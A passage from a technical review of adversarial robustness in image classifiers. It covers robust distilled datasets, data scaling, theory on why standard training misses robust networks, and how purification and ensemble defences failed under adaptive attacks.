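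GUARD (Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated attacks during distillation by penalising curvature, which is how much the gradient changes when an image moves a short way in the direction that raises the loss. With lower curvature, a small perturbation should raise the loss less. Lai and colleagues object that GUARD was tested only against relatively weak attacks. This matters because penalising the gradients that attacks use might weaken the attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

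ROME, another 2025 method, works on representations. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, describe it as a weighted sum of two losses on the synthetic images. The first is the usual classification loss. The second attacks each synthetic image and compares the average representation of a class before and after:

$$L_{\text{rob}} = \sum_{c} \Big\lVert \mathbb{E}\big[e(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[e(\tilde{x})\big] \Big\rVert^2$$

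$e(x)$ is the representation of a clean image, $e(\tilde{x})$ is the representation of its attacked version, and both averages are over the images of class $c$. Matching averages can miss damage to single images. If an attack moves the representation of one cat image by +3 along some direction and that of another by −3, the average does not change and this loss is zero, even if the network now misclassifies both.

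Li, Ma and colleagues designed C2R to fix this. It attacks each image and measures the margin $m$, the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one, then gives the image a score of $\max(0, 1-m)$. For example, attacked images with margins of 3, 0.2 and −1.5 score 0, 0.8 and 2.5. C2R processes the images with the highest scores first, so that training concentrates on the hardest cases. It also replaces the comparison of averages with a contrastive loss, which pulls each image towards its own attacked version and others of the same class, and pushes it away from images of other classes.

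To save time, C2R reuses the previous perturbation of an image where that still works. Otherwise it computes one gradient and tries two or three step sizes. This runs 1.4 times as fast as ordinary PGD and lowers average robust accuracy by about 0.2 points.

### Stronger attacks and larger budgets

Li, Ma and colleagues followed the six-attack test protocol of DD-RobustBench, a 2025 benchmark for the robustness of distilled datasets. The table shows part of their results for CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class and a small convolutional network. D4M generates its images with a diffusion model and has no component meant for robustness. VMI is an iterative version of FGSM that adds momentum and corrects its direction with gradients from nearby points.

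| Attack | Budget | D4M | ROME | C2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.81% | 60.21% | 64.73% |
| AutoAttack | 1/255 | 43.00% | 38.73% | 40.67% |
| AutoAttack | 2/255 | 21.77% | 18.99% | 22.49% |
| AutoAttack | 3/255 | 9.45% | 8.29% | 8.67% |
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 3.50% | 3.10% | 3.56% |
| PGD | 2/255 | 23.08% | 20.90% | 27.04% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.06% | 2.18% | 2.58% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 0.86% | 0.68% | 0.91% |
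| VMI | 8/255 | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

C2R's accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 22.49% at 2/255 to 3.56% at 4/255. At the usual 8/255, its accuracy is only 2.58% even under PGD. Giving every image the same label would do better, with 10% accuracy at any perturbation size.

The comparison with D4M is more damaging. Under PGD at 2/255, C2R leads it by four points. Under AutoAttack the lead is 0.7 points at 2/255 and 0.06 at 4/255, and D4M is ahead at 1/255 and 3/255, with five points more clean accuracy. So at this size, nearly all of the benefit of designing the dataset for robustness disappears under the stronger attack. (Li, Ma and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the usual set of fixed attacks but cite a paper on a different one, Adaptive Auto Attack, so it is uncertain exactly which they ran.)

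Some of the scores also suggest gradient masking. PGD should be stronger than FGSM, but at 8/255 it leaves C2R with almost three times as much accuracy as FGSM does, and VMI is far stronger than both. ROME's results show the same pattern, while PGD works normally on D4M. This hints that C2R and ROME, the two methods that run attacks while making their images, produce networks on which PGD works badly. At 2/255, PGD is also weaker than FGSM on C2R by less than a point with 1, 5, 10 and 30 images per class, but half a point stronger with 50.

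MAT's results contain a similar oddity. With one image per class and a budget of 4/255, Lai and colleagues' baseline has 6.48% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 8.21% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes a longer and better-tuned version of PGD, so accuracy under it should not be higher. The scores vary by about a point between training runs, which might account for part of the difference if the two tests used different networks. MAT has 14.33% accuracy under PGD and 12.21% under AutoAttack, so its lead over the baseline is about eight points under PGD but only four under the stronger attack.

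DD-RobustBench also reports a drop rate, the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes. Li, Ma and colleagues present a low drop rate as a strength of C2R. But the measure favours weak classifiers, and a network that always gives the same label would have a drop rate of zero. With one image per class, C2R has 35.04% clean accuracy and 23.84% under PGD at 2/255, a drop rate of 32%. With 50 images per class, both accuracies are higher, at 64.73% and 27.04%, but the drop rate rises to 58%.

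### Is the small size to blame?

These distilled datasets contain very few images, the tests use small networks, and training includes no attacks. Any of these could cause a low score.

The small networks are not the main limit on robustness. Tsilivis and colleagues' simple CNN also has three convolutional layers, and after adversarial training on all of CIFAR-10 its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 26.18%. Switching to a larger network did not help either. When Lai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on MAT's images, which were made for a small network with one image per class, its accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was 7.06%, half that of the small network.

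Training on fewer images reduces robustness somewhat. Wu and colleagues made versions of their robust dataset with 10% and 20% as many images. At 2/255, AutoAttack accuracy was 37.69% and 43.87%, compared with 54.74% at full size. The networks had already learned from the original CIFAR-10, so a small dataset probably reduces robustness more than these figures show.

Adding images to the smallest datasets often lowers robust accuracy. With C2R, going from one image per class to 50 raises clean accuracy by about 30 points, but AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 falls from 13.36% to 3.56%. MAT's accuracy under PGD at the same budget falls from 14.33% to 10.72%. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute C2R's smaller decline between 10 and 50 images to classes overlapping near the decision boundaries. Alternatively, a network trained on one image per class may be able to learn only coarse patterns, such as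 overall colour, which small perturbations barely affect. More images would let it learn finer patterns that raise clean accuracy but are easier to attack. In that case, we could infer little about the distillation method from the best scores at one image per class.

The adv-KIP and Ilyas-type datasets gave almost no robustness at 8/255 even with 40,000 or more images, so the data-only approach also fails at full size. A small dataset makes the failure worse but is not the original cause. Neither the MAT nor the C2R experiments include the most informative control, which would be adversarial training on the same 500 images with the same network.

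The failure at larger budgets occurs on ImageNette as well as CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, which consists of ten easy ImageNet classes at 128 × 128 pixels, C2R with ten images per class has 63.80% clean accuracy. Its accuracy falls to 26.10%, 5.10% and 0.60% under PGD at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

### Ordinary photographs by the billion

Another way to change the data is to collect much more of it. A network that has seen billions of varied photographs might rely less on fragile patterns, without anyone editing an image. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 existing vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The models included ordinary classifiers, self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2, and CLIP and SigLIP, whose image encoders learn by matching pictures to captions. All 36 classified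 ImageNet photographs. The CLIP models did so without extra training, by matching each photograph to phrases such as "a photo of a fox".

Unlike PGD, the attacks used no gradients and had no limit on the size of the change, provided people could still recognise the picture. The six categories were random perturbations, two types of semi-transparent geometric pattern laid over the image, pasted-in objects, common corruptions such as noise and blur, and artistic renditions of the same classes. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the change, and averaged it over the six categories.

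The average success rate fell slowly as training sets grew. With $x$ as the number of training images, the fitted line was

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} x$$

The line gives 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion. An 18,000-fold increase in data therefore goes with a drop of 13 points, or about three points for each tenfold increase. A tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of 13.4 points, about as much as the whole range of dataset sizes.

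Larger models tend to have larger training sets (the correlation is 0.59), so each slope probably includes some of the other variable's effect. The models also differ in architecture, training method and how carefully their images were selected, so neither slope isolates the effect of model size or training set size.

How training data is selected may matter more than how much of it there is. The most robust model was the largest DINOv2, which was trained on a curated collection and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. The best SigLIP models came close but used about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models, trained on web images and captions, were less robust than the size of their training sets would predict, which Zimmerli and colleagues blame on the quality of that data. Within a single CLIP architecture, however, more data almost always helped. One Swin model also did well with comparatively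 little data, reaching an attack success rate of 16.8% after training on ImageNet and its larger 21,000-class version.

They also fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with geometric patterns over half of the images. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the patterns do not depend on the network's weights, so it is closer to data augmentation. The networks learned to cope with new arrangements of the patterns but not with new colours. Six people who took a ten-class version of the test scored above 93% at every level of difficulty, including levels where most of the models did much worse.

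The study cannot show whether more data helps against a white-box attacker. All its changes to the images are fixed in advance or random, whereas PGD searches for the change that most increases a particular network's loss. A network can resist random changes and still be vulnerable to adversarial ones, as were the MNIST networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise.

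## Why does ordinary training miss robust solutions?

A large network has many sets of weights that fit the training images. Some may be robust and others not, so whether standard training produces a robust network depends on which ones gradient descent tends to find, a tendency called its implicit bias. Several papers have worked out this bias for artificial datasets simple enough for proofs. On most of these datasets, a robust network exists but standard training does not find it.

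### Clusters that are far apart

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied inputs of $d$ numbers that form $k$ clusters, each with one label, +1 or −1. The cluster centres lie $\sqrt d$ from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions. In the first layer of their two-layer network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias and outputs the result, or zero if it is negative. The second layer adds up these outputs with positive or negative weights, and the sign of the total is the predicted label.

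Take $d$ = 10,000, so that every centre is 100 from the origin, and four clusters at exact right angles. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 have −1. Let $c_j$ be how far an input lies in the direction of centre $j$. An input at centre 1 has $c_1 = 100$ and zero for the other three. Two very different networks classify all four centres correctly:

$$N_{\text{separate}} = \sum_{j} y_j \max(0,\; 0.04\,c_j - 2)$$

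$$N_{\text{average}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.01(c_1+c_2)\big) - \max\big(0,\; 0.01(c_3+c_4)\big)$$

The first network has one neuron per cluster, which outputs zero until the input is halfway to that cluster's centre. The second has one neuron per label, whose weights point towards the average of that label's clusters.

Suppose an attacker starts at centre 1, lowers $c_1$ and $c_2$ by 25, and raises $c_3$ and $c_4$ by 25. This change has a Euclidean length of 50 and reduces the averaging network's output from 1 to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so any larger change in the same direction flips the label. In the separate network, neuron 1 still gives 0.04 × 75 − 2 = 1 and the others give 0, so the label stays the same. To flip it, the attacker must lower $c_1$ to 50 and raise $c_3$ to 50, a change of length 70.7. That is halfway to a centre with the opposite label, so no classifier could protect both clusters against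 larger changes.

With only four clusters, the two networks do not differ much. The gap widens as clusters are added, because the attacker can spread the change over more directions:

| Clusters | Change in each $c_j$ | Length that flips the averaging network | Length that flips the separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 70.7 |
| 16 | 6.25 | 25 | 70.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 70.7 |

The averaging network fails under a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/k}$. Frei and colleagues proved that standard training leads to networks with the same weakness. These networks classify new examples almost perfectly, but a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips nearly all of their predictions. Apart from its sign, the perturbation is the same for every example and every network that training might produce, which matches the observation that real adversarial examples often transfer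 between networks. Making the network wider does not remove the weakness. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is robust on tightly packed clusters, so the training data contain the information that robustness requires.

The proof relies on earlier results about gradient descent with very small steps. Once such training reaches a low enough loss, the weights approach a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights and biases while keeping a margin of at least 1 on every training example. In the four-cluster example, when each network is scaled to have a margin of exactly 1, half this sum is about 0.03 for the averaging network and about 4 for the separate one, mainly because the separate network has large biases. This comparison only suggests why training leads to averaging, since a stationary point need not be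 the minimum.

The theorem covers two-layer networks, two labels and Euclidean perturbations. It also assumes so few clusters that a linear classifier can separate the labels, and it gives little information when $k$ is small. Frei and colleagues expect the result to hold for many more clusters but have not proved it.

### Labelling the clusters

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved more directly in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent finds the averaging network. They followed the weights from very small random values through a finite number of training steps and showed that each neuron ends up close to the average of its label's cluster centres. The proof keeps the second layer fixed and needs $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which is far from realistic. However, averaging also appeared in their simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

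Li, Pan and colleagues also found a remedy that changes the labels but not the inputs or the training method. If each example is labelled with its cluster instead of +1 or −1, standard training gives each neuron the direction of a single cluster. The network then has one output per cluster, and adding up the probabilities for each original label turns it back into a two-label classifier. They proved that this classifier withstands perturbations proportional to $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible up to a constant. The finer labels don't guarantee this robustness, because another network fits all the cluster labels and fails at $\sqrt{d/k}$, but gradient descent does not produce it.

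So on this dataset, changing only the labels is enough to make the network robust. The effect is much weaker on photographs. Li, Pan and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, then trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the ten original labels. On the two-group task, the network trained on ten labels was more robust to PGD. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on all ten labels and still have almost no robustness at the usual budgets. Making them robust through labels alone would take much finer labels, if it is possible at all. *Feature Averaging* cites two studies in which labelling the parts of objects made recognition more robust.

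### Small mixtures in the weights

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses data that look more like images. Each input is the sum of about $s$ patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise. The dictionary has $d$ patterns, all at right angles to each other, and $s$ is much smaller than $d$. Each pattern in the input counts toward one of two labels, and the input gets the label with the higher count. This is a sparse coding model, which researchers have long used for images and sound.

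A robust network could have one neuron for each pattern $M_j$, with a threshold that silences the neuron when its pattern is absent. Standard training of a two-layer network comes close to this. Up to constants, a typical useful neuron ends up with the weights

$$w_j \approx M_j + \frac{s}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} \pm M_i$$

where each sign follows the label that pattern $i$ votes for. The second term is the dense mixture, a faint trace of every other pattern in the dictionary.

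Suppose there are 10,000 patterns and each image contains 25, each with strength 0.2, which gives the image length 1. With the unknown constants set to 1, each pattern in the mixture has weight 0.0025. A neuron responds to its own pattern with 0.2. The mixture typically adds only about 0.0025, because few patterns are present and their contributions partly cancel.

An attacker can shift all 10,000 patterns by 0.002 each, always against the correct label. This perturbation has a length of 0.2, a fifth of the image's. It changes the mixture's response by 10,000 × 0.0025 × 0.002 = 0.05, about twenty times what the image contributed. All 25 active neurons change in the same direction, so the network's output moves by 1.25. If each neuron has a threshold of 0.1, the 25 votes are worth 0.1 each and typically add up to a lead of about 0.5. The shift of 1.25 exceeds that lead, so the label flips.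 Without the mixtures, the same perturbation would move the output by only 0.05.

The mixture's response to a clean image slightly favours the correct label, so each step of gradient descent adds a little more of the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li showed that even a network that starts with pure patterns would pick up mixtures in standard training. These mixtures have so little effect on clean images that training does not remove them.

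They proved that after standard training, the network has near-perfect clean accuracy but near-zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data and a penalty on large weights. Overfitting therefore doesn't explain the low robust accuracy. Continuing from the same weights with adversarial training removes the mixtures and makes the network robust to perturbations nearly as large as any classifier could withstand. The weights change very little overall. In this model, adversarial training mostly cleans up existing features rather than learning new ones.

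Experiments with deeper networks are consistent with this. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 had over 80% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. After adversarial training in the Euclidean norm, it had over 65% clean and over 42% robust accuracy. Most of its neurons' weights still pointed in nearly the same direction as before.

Another of their theorems is relevant to the kernel classifiers that Tsilivis and colleagues used to optimise their datasets. On sparse data of this kind, no classifier built on the neural tangent kernel of the two-layer network can do much better than guessing under attack, even at a tiny maximum-norm budget. This holds for any choice of weights, so a better training set would not help such a classifier. However, the theorem assumes a kernel from a network of finite width, whereas Tsilivis and colleagues used kernels from infinitely wide networks. It also does not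 limit what a real network could learn from an optimised dataset.

### A race between strong and weak features

In the previous two models, each cluster centre or dictionary pattern is fairly robust by itself, and the weakness comes from how the network combines them. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) instead uses data that contains both robust and non-robust features. Each input consists of patches, like small regions of a photograph. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many more contain a weak feature that looks almost like noise, such as the texture of its fur. The learner is a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch.

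The network's weights for a class are roughly $A$ times the strong feature plus $B$ times the weak one. Early in standard training, both coefficients grow at a rate that depends on their current size:

$$\text{growth of } A \;\propto\; A^2 \sum_{\text{strong patches}} \alpha^3, \qquad \text{growth of } B \;\propto\; B^2 \sum_{\text{weak patches}} \beta^3$$

Here α and β are the strengths of the two features. The powers come from an activation function that is cubic near zero. In Li and Li's simulation, each input has one strong patch with α = 2 and 15 weak patches with β = 1. The sums are then 8 and 15, so the weak feature grows faster even though it is half as strong.

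Because of the squares, this modest advantage becomes decisive. If both coefficients start at 0.01 and follow these growth rates exactly, $A$ is only about 0.02 when $B$ reaches 1. The network then classifies the training data well, so the loss is small and little gradient remains to strengthen $A$. Li and Li proved that standard training ends with near-perfect clean accuracy and near-zero robust accuracy whenever the weak features dominate in this way.

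Under adversarial training, the network also learns the weak feature first. The attack in the proof takes one step whose size depends on the gradient, so it has little effect while the weights are small. Once $B$ is large enough, the attack can erase the weak feature from every patch, and $B$ stops growing. The budget is too small to erase the strong feature, so $A$ keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, the budget was 1.2, which removes a feature of strength 1 but only reduces a feature of strength 2 to 0.8. Robust accuracy stayed at zero for about 150 epochs and then began to rise.

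The proof assumes that the budget falls between the strengths of the two features, an assumption about the data that largely guarantees the conclusion. It also shows single-step training succeeding, but in practice FGSM training can collapse, so the model leaves out something important about real networks. Li and Li found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and two sets of digit images, MNIST and SVHN. However, to measure how well networks learned robust features, they used images made from an adversarially trained network, much as Ilyas and colleagues made their robust dataset, so it is not very surprising that adversarially trained networks did well on them.

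A robust dataset would probably work for the patch data, because blanking out the weak patches would leave only the strong feature for standard training to learn. The cluster data is harder to repair this way. Its averaged direction is also a useful, non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, but that direction is the sum of the cluster centres, so removing it from the inputs would change the clusters.

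Proofs about adversarial training are more advanced for linear classifiers. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that, for logistic regression under a maximum-norm attack, gradient descent tends towards the weights with the largest worst-case margin. An earlier proof needed extremely small steps. Linear models are less helpful for explaining why standard training fails because, as Li and Li note, standard and adversarial training of a linear classifier converge to the same direction on some clustered data when the attack has a Euclidean budget.

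### Adversarial examples without useful features

The case for robust datasets rests on the idea that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the label but are fragile. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that a network can also have other weaknesses.

Ordinary PGD aimed at a chosen class tends to add real traces of that class. An attack that turns a dog into a plane might make the image bluer, for instance, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted adversarial examples without such traces, so the attack had to fool one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained from different random weights, still gave the correct label:

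$$\min_{x'} \; L(f, x', y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack and the $f_i$ are the other ten. Any pattern that most networks associate with the target class would raise the second term, so the attack avoids it.

Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network and used them to repeat Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-order relabelling experiment. A network that learns from the perturbations labels ordinary test images correctly, while one that learns from the visible objects gives them the next label in the order.

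| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools its own target | Fools a new network | After retraining: true label | After retraining: next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, maximum norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fools its target network almost every time, but its examples rarely fool another network, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about the true classes. Training on a dataset stripped of every useful but fragile pattern could therefore still produce vulnerable networks. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but reply that fixing these weaknesses would not be enough while networks also use features that are predictive but fragile.

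Nakkiran's second example uses the artificial dataset of squares mentioned earlier, but with 10% of the labels wrong. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise. Pixel values are close to −1 or 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed on almost all test images when the change was just 0.01. Fitting the wrong labels required a boundary very close to many ordinary images. Stopping after one epoch gave a robust network. Correct labels also prevent the problem, so it would be misleading to blame only the training or only the data.

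### Fragile parts of robust patterns

Editing photographs is easiest if the fragile patterns are separate from the objects, like a faint watermark. But the fragile patterns might be small parts of the patterns that people recognise. For example, the texture of a dog's nose may predict "dog" well and be easy to alter, but it is also part of the shape of the head.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this with two of Ilyas and colleagues' constructions. They trained a network on relabelled adversarial examples, from which it should learn only non-robust features, and evaluated it on images made with an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should do no better than chance.

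With random new labels, faint robust features in the perturbations can distort the result. Goh found in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that they could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in one version of the experiment. Springer and colleagues therefore also trained a network on the fixed-order version, which avoids this problem. On the images made with robust networks, this network scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10 (chance is 10%) and between 21.8% and 24.4% on nine groups of ImageNet classes, about twice chance.

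Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. The ImageNet result is reasonably strong, but the effect on CIFAR-10 is small. Some of the above-chance accuracy could instead come from useful non-robust features that the image-altering procedure failed to remove.

If fragile and robust features are entangled, removing the fragile ones from a photograph would damage patterns that a robust classifier needs, so a robust dataset would lose some useful information. This loss would be a drawback of robust datasets, but it would not prove that they cannot work, since adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy too.

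### What the proofs allow a dataset to do

The theorems about clusters and sparse patterns assume fixed training data and describe which networks standard training finds. They show that standard training can miss a robust solution even when the data permit one. But anyone who builds a robust dataset can change the data, and the theorems don't necessarily apply to the new data.

In the cluster example, a single perturbation flips the network's prediction on nearly every input, so someone could add copies of the training inputs with this perturbation and the correct labels. The averaging network would misclassify the copies, so training would have to find other weights. These might be robust or might be weak in some new direction, and Frei and colleagues' theorem does not show which. In a footnote, Allen-Zhu and Li mention a similar possibility, adding dense mixtures directly to the training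 data. They also stress that vulnerability in their model requires both the bias of gradient descent and the sparse structure of the data, and that on some other simple datasets standard training is as robust as possible.

Some dataset might therefore still make standard training robust on photographs. The evidence against the existing robust datasets is that they failed when tested at the usual budgets. The proofs do suggest why a dataset that works is hard to build. Training images can correct only those weaknesses that affect the network's output on those images, and a deep network may have a great many that don't. Adversarial training searches for such weaknesses again at every step, using the current weights.

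The theorems concern whether adversarial examples exist, so they don't explain the extreme confidence that made PGD fail to find them in networks trained on the adv-KIP and Ilyas-type datasets.

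## Can another change to the model replace adversarial training?

The proofs about implicit bias cover only standard training of ordinary networks on fixed data, so a different kind of network, or an extra step that cleans each image before classification, could still give robustness without adversarial training. Researchers have published many such defences, and often reported higher robust accuracy than adversarial training had at the time. Most of those that others re-tested failed against attacks designed for them. The clearest exceptions have a mathematical guarantee, but that guarantee is hard to extend to the usual maximum-norm budget.

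### The record up to 2020

Athalye and colleagues looked at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and examined the nine accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly under each paper's own threat model. The table shows four of the seven. The first and last rows are for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, and the other two are for ImageNet.

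| Defence | What it does to the image | Reported accuracy under attack | After an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the size and adds a border at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards one that a generative model finds more probable | 46% | 9% |

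Thermometer encoding shows why the attack had to be adapted. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves this code the same, so the slope is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass and the slope of a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to zero.

The inventors of thermometer encoding also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack lowered that to 30%, well below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept without the encoding. The inventors had trained their network against a weaker attack, so it never learned to withstand the stronger one. PixelDefend also failed to make an adversarially trained network more robust.

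The paper that introduced random resizing described an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over random draws was enough to break the defence.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower either one's robustness below what had been claimed. One was Mądry and colleagues' network. The other was trained partly on saved adversarial examples from an earlier network and partly on single-step attacks. Its accuracy under attack was only about 15% at half the usual perturbation budget, compared with over 70% for Mądry and colleagues' method.

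After 2018, more inventors ran adaptive attacks on their own defences, but this did not solve the problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Tramèr and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all, although the inventors of each had attempted an adaptive evaluation.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that would be instructive, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate how often defences fail. The 2018 result is better evidence of the failure rate because it covers a whole class of papers from one conference. Both studies show that an inventor's own attack is a poor test of a defence, even when the inventor knows the defence well and tries to adapt the attack to it.

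### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Adversarial purification leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove the perturbation from the image first. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a version called DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model and works in two steps. The first adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the possibly attacked image $x_a$:

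$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

The second removes the noise with the diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. A smaller α means more noise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the object in the picture.

If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 40 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. An attack that moved every pixel value by eight steps now shifts each one by 7.6 steps, far less than the noise.

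The 3,072 small changes can still be detected together, however. Their combined Euclidean length is about 420 steps, while the noise along the direction of the perturbation still has a standard deviation of 40. For anything that responds to the whole pattern, the perturbation is therefore about ten times as large as the noise, just as 900 weak features become reliable when added up. Whether the perturbation survives depends on the diffusion model.

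Nie and colleagues proved two theorems, but neither guarantees robustness. The first shows that the distribution of attacked images approaches that of clean images as noise increases, but not that the two are close at the noise level the defence uses. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original. This bound is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it is smallest when there is no purification.

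The evidence for DiffPure therefore came from attacks, which were hard to run. An attack needs the gradient through the whole purification, and *ADBM* (2024) explains that computing it through dozens of denoising steps takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. Under attacks that used these gradients, DiffPure scored 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with one classifier and 71.29% with a larger one. Nie and colleagues reported that it beat adversarial training by up to 5.44 points.

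The adjoint method gives the exact gradient only if the numerical solver is accurate. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced it with a shortened purification that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The shortened version fits in memory, so its gradient could be computed directly and used to attack the full defence. The PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws.

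| Attack on DiffPure at 8/255 | Source of the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | A smooth stand-in for the purification | 81.45% |
| PGD | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened purification | 63.60% |
| PGD | Shortened purification | 46.84% |

Every row tests the same defence, yet its score ranges from 81% to 47%. Better gradients account for 27 points of the difference between the two PGD results. Even with those gradients, AutoAttack overstated robustness by 17 points. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with averaging for this kind of defence. *DiffAttack* (2023) used a different attack and got almost the same figures, 46.88% and 45.31% for the two classifiers.

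Other test-time defences lost even more in Lee and Kim's tests. One diffusion method, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO, which does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero. Another defence, SODEF, made its underlying classifier easier to attack, lowering its score from 53.69% to 49.28%.

DiffPure's robust accuracy of 47% was slightly above the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under AutoAttack, and DiffPure's classifier had never trained on an attacked image. On the 2023 evidence, purification looked like a partial substitute for early adversarial training. However, Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion purification collapses when the attack uses correct gradients and samples the randomness properly. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this.

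### An ensemble over several resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that combines many predictions within one network. It has three parts:

1. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions. Each copy is a reduced version with random noise, enlarged to the original size and given more noise. The network receives all the copies at once.
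2. It adds a small classifier to several intermediate layers, so each of these layers gives its own score for every class.
3. It combines the scores with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to be harder to manipulate than an average.

The design is meant to make an attacker fool several resolutions and several layers with one perturbation. The third part matters because an attacker can easily distort an average. If three layers give "cat" scores of 5, 4 and 6, lowering the last score to −100 reduces the average to about −30, while the median only falls from 5 to 4.

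These features also make the defence hard to test. Besides the random noise, the implementation adds random shifts and random changes in contrast and colour. A rule like the median makes testing harder too, because its gradient at any moment comes from only one layer. An attack that follows this gradient gets no information about the other layers, and its target changes whenever a different layer becomes the median.

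*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions cause gradient masking, and that standard adaptive techniques remove most of the reported robustness. The attacks relied on two known ideas, averaging over random draws and replacing an awkward step when computing gradients, which both date from Athalye and colleagues' work or earlier.

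### Guarantees against every attack

A certified defence avoids this cycle by proving that no attack within a given distance can succeed. The certified radius of an image is a distance within which the predicted label provably stays the same. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget, and a stronger attack cannot lower this share.

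One way to get a certificate is to limit how much the network can amplify a change to its input. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. Khan and colleagues combine such a network with a prototype classifier, which gives an image the label of the nearest stored example in the network's output space. If the classifier withstands a shift of size ε in that space, the whole model withstands a change of size ε/L to the image.

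Suppose an image's representation lies at distance 3 from the nearest prototype of the correct class and 7 from the nearest wrong one. A shift of 2 can at most raise the first distance to 5 and lower the second to 5, so no smaller shift can change the label. If L is 4, the certified radius in the image is 2/4 = 0.5. If L is 40, it is 0.05, so a certificate for the last layer alone is weak evidence that the label is robust to changes in the image.

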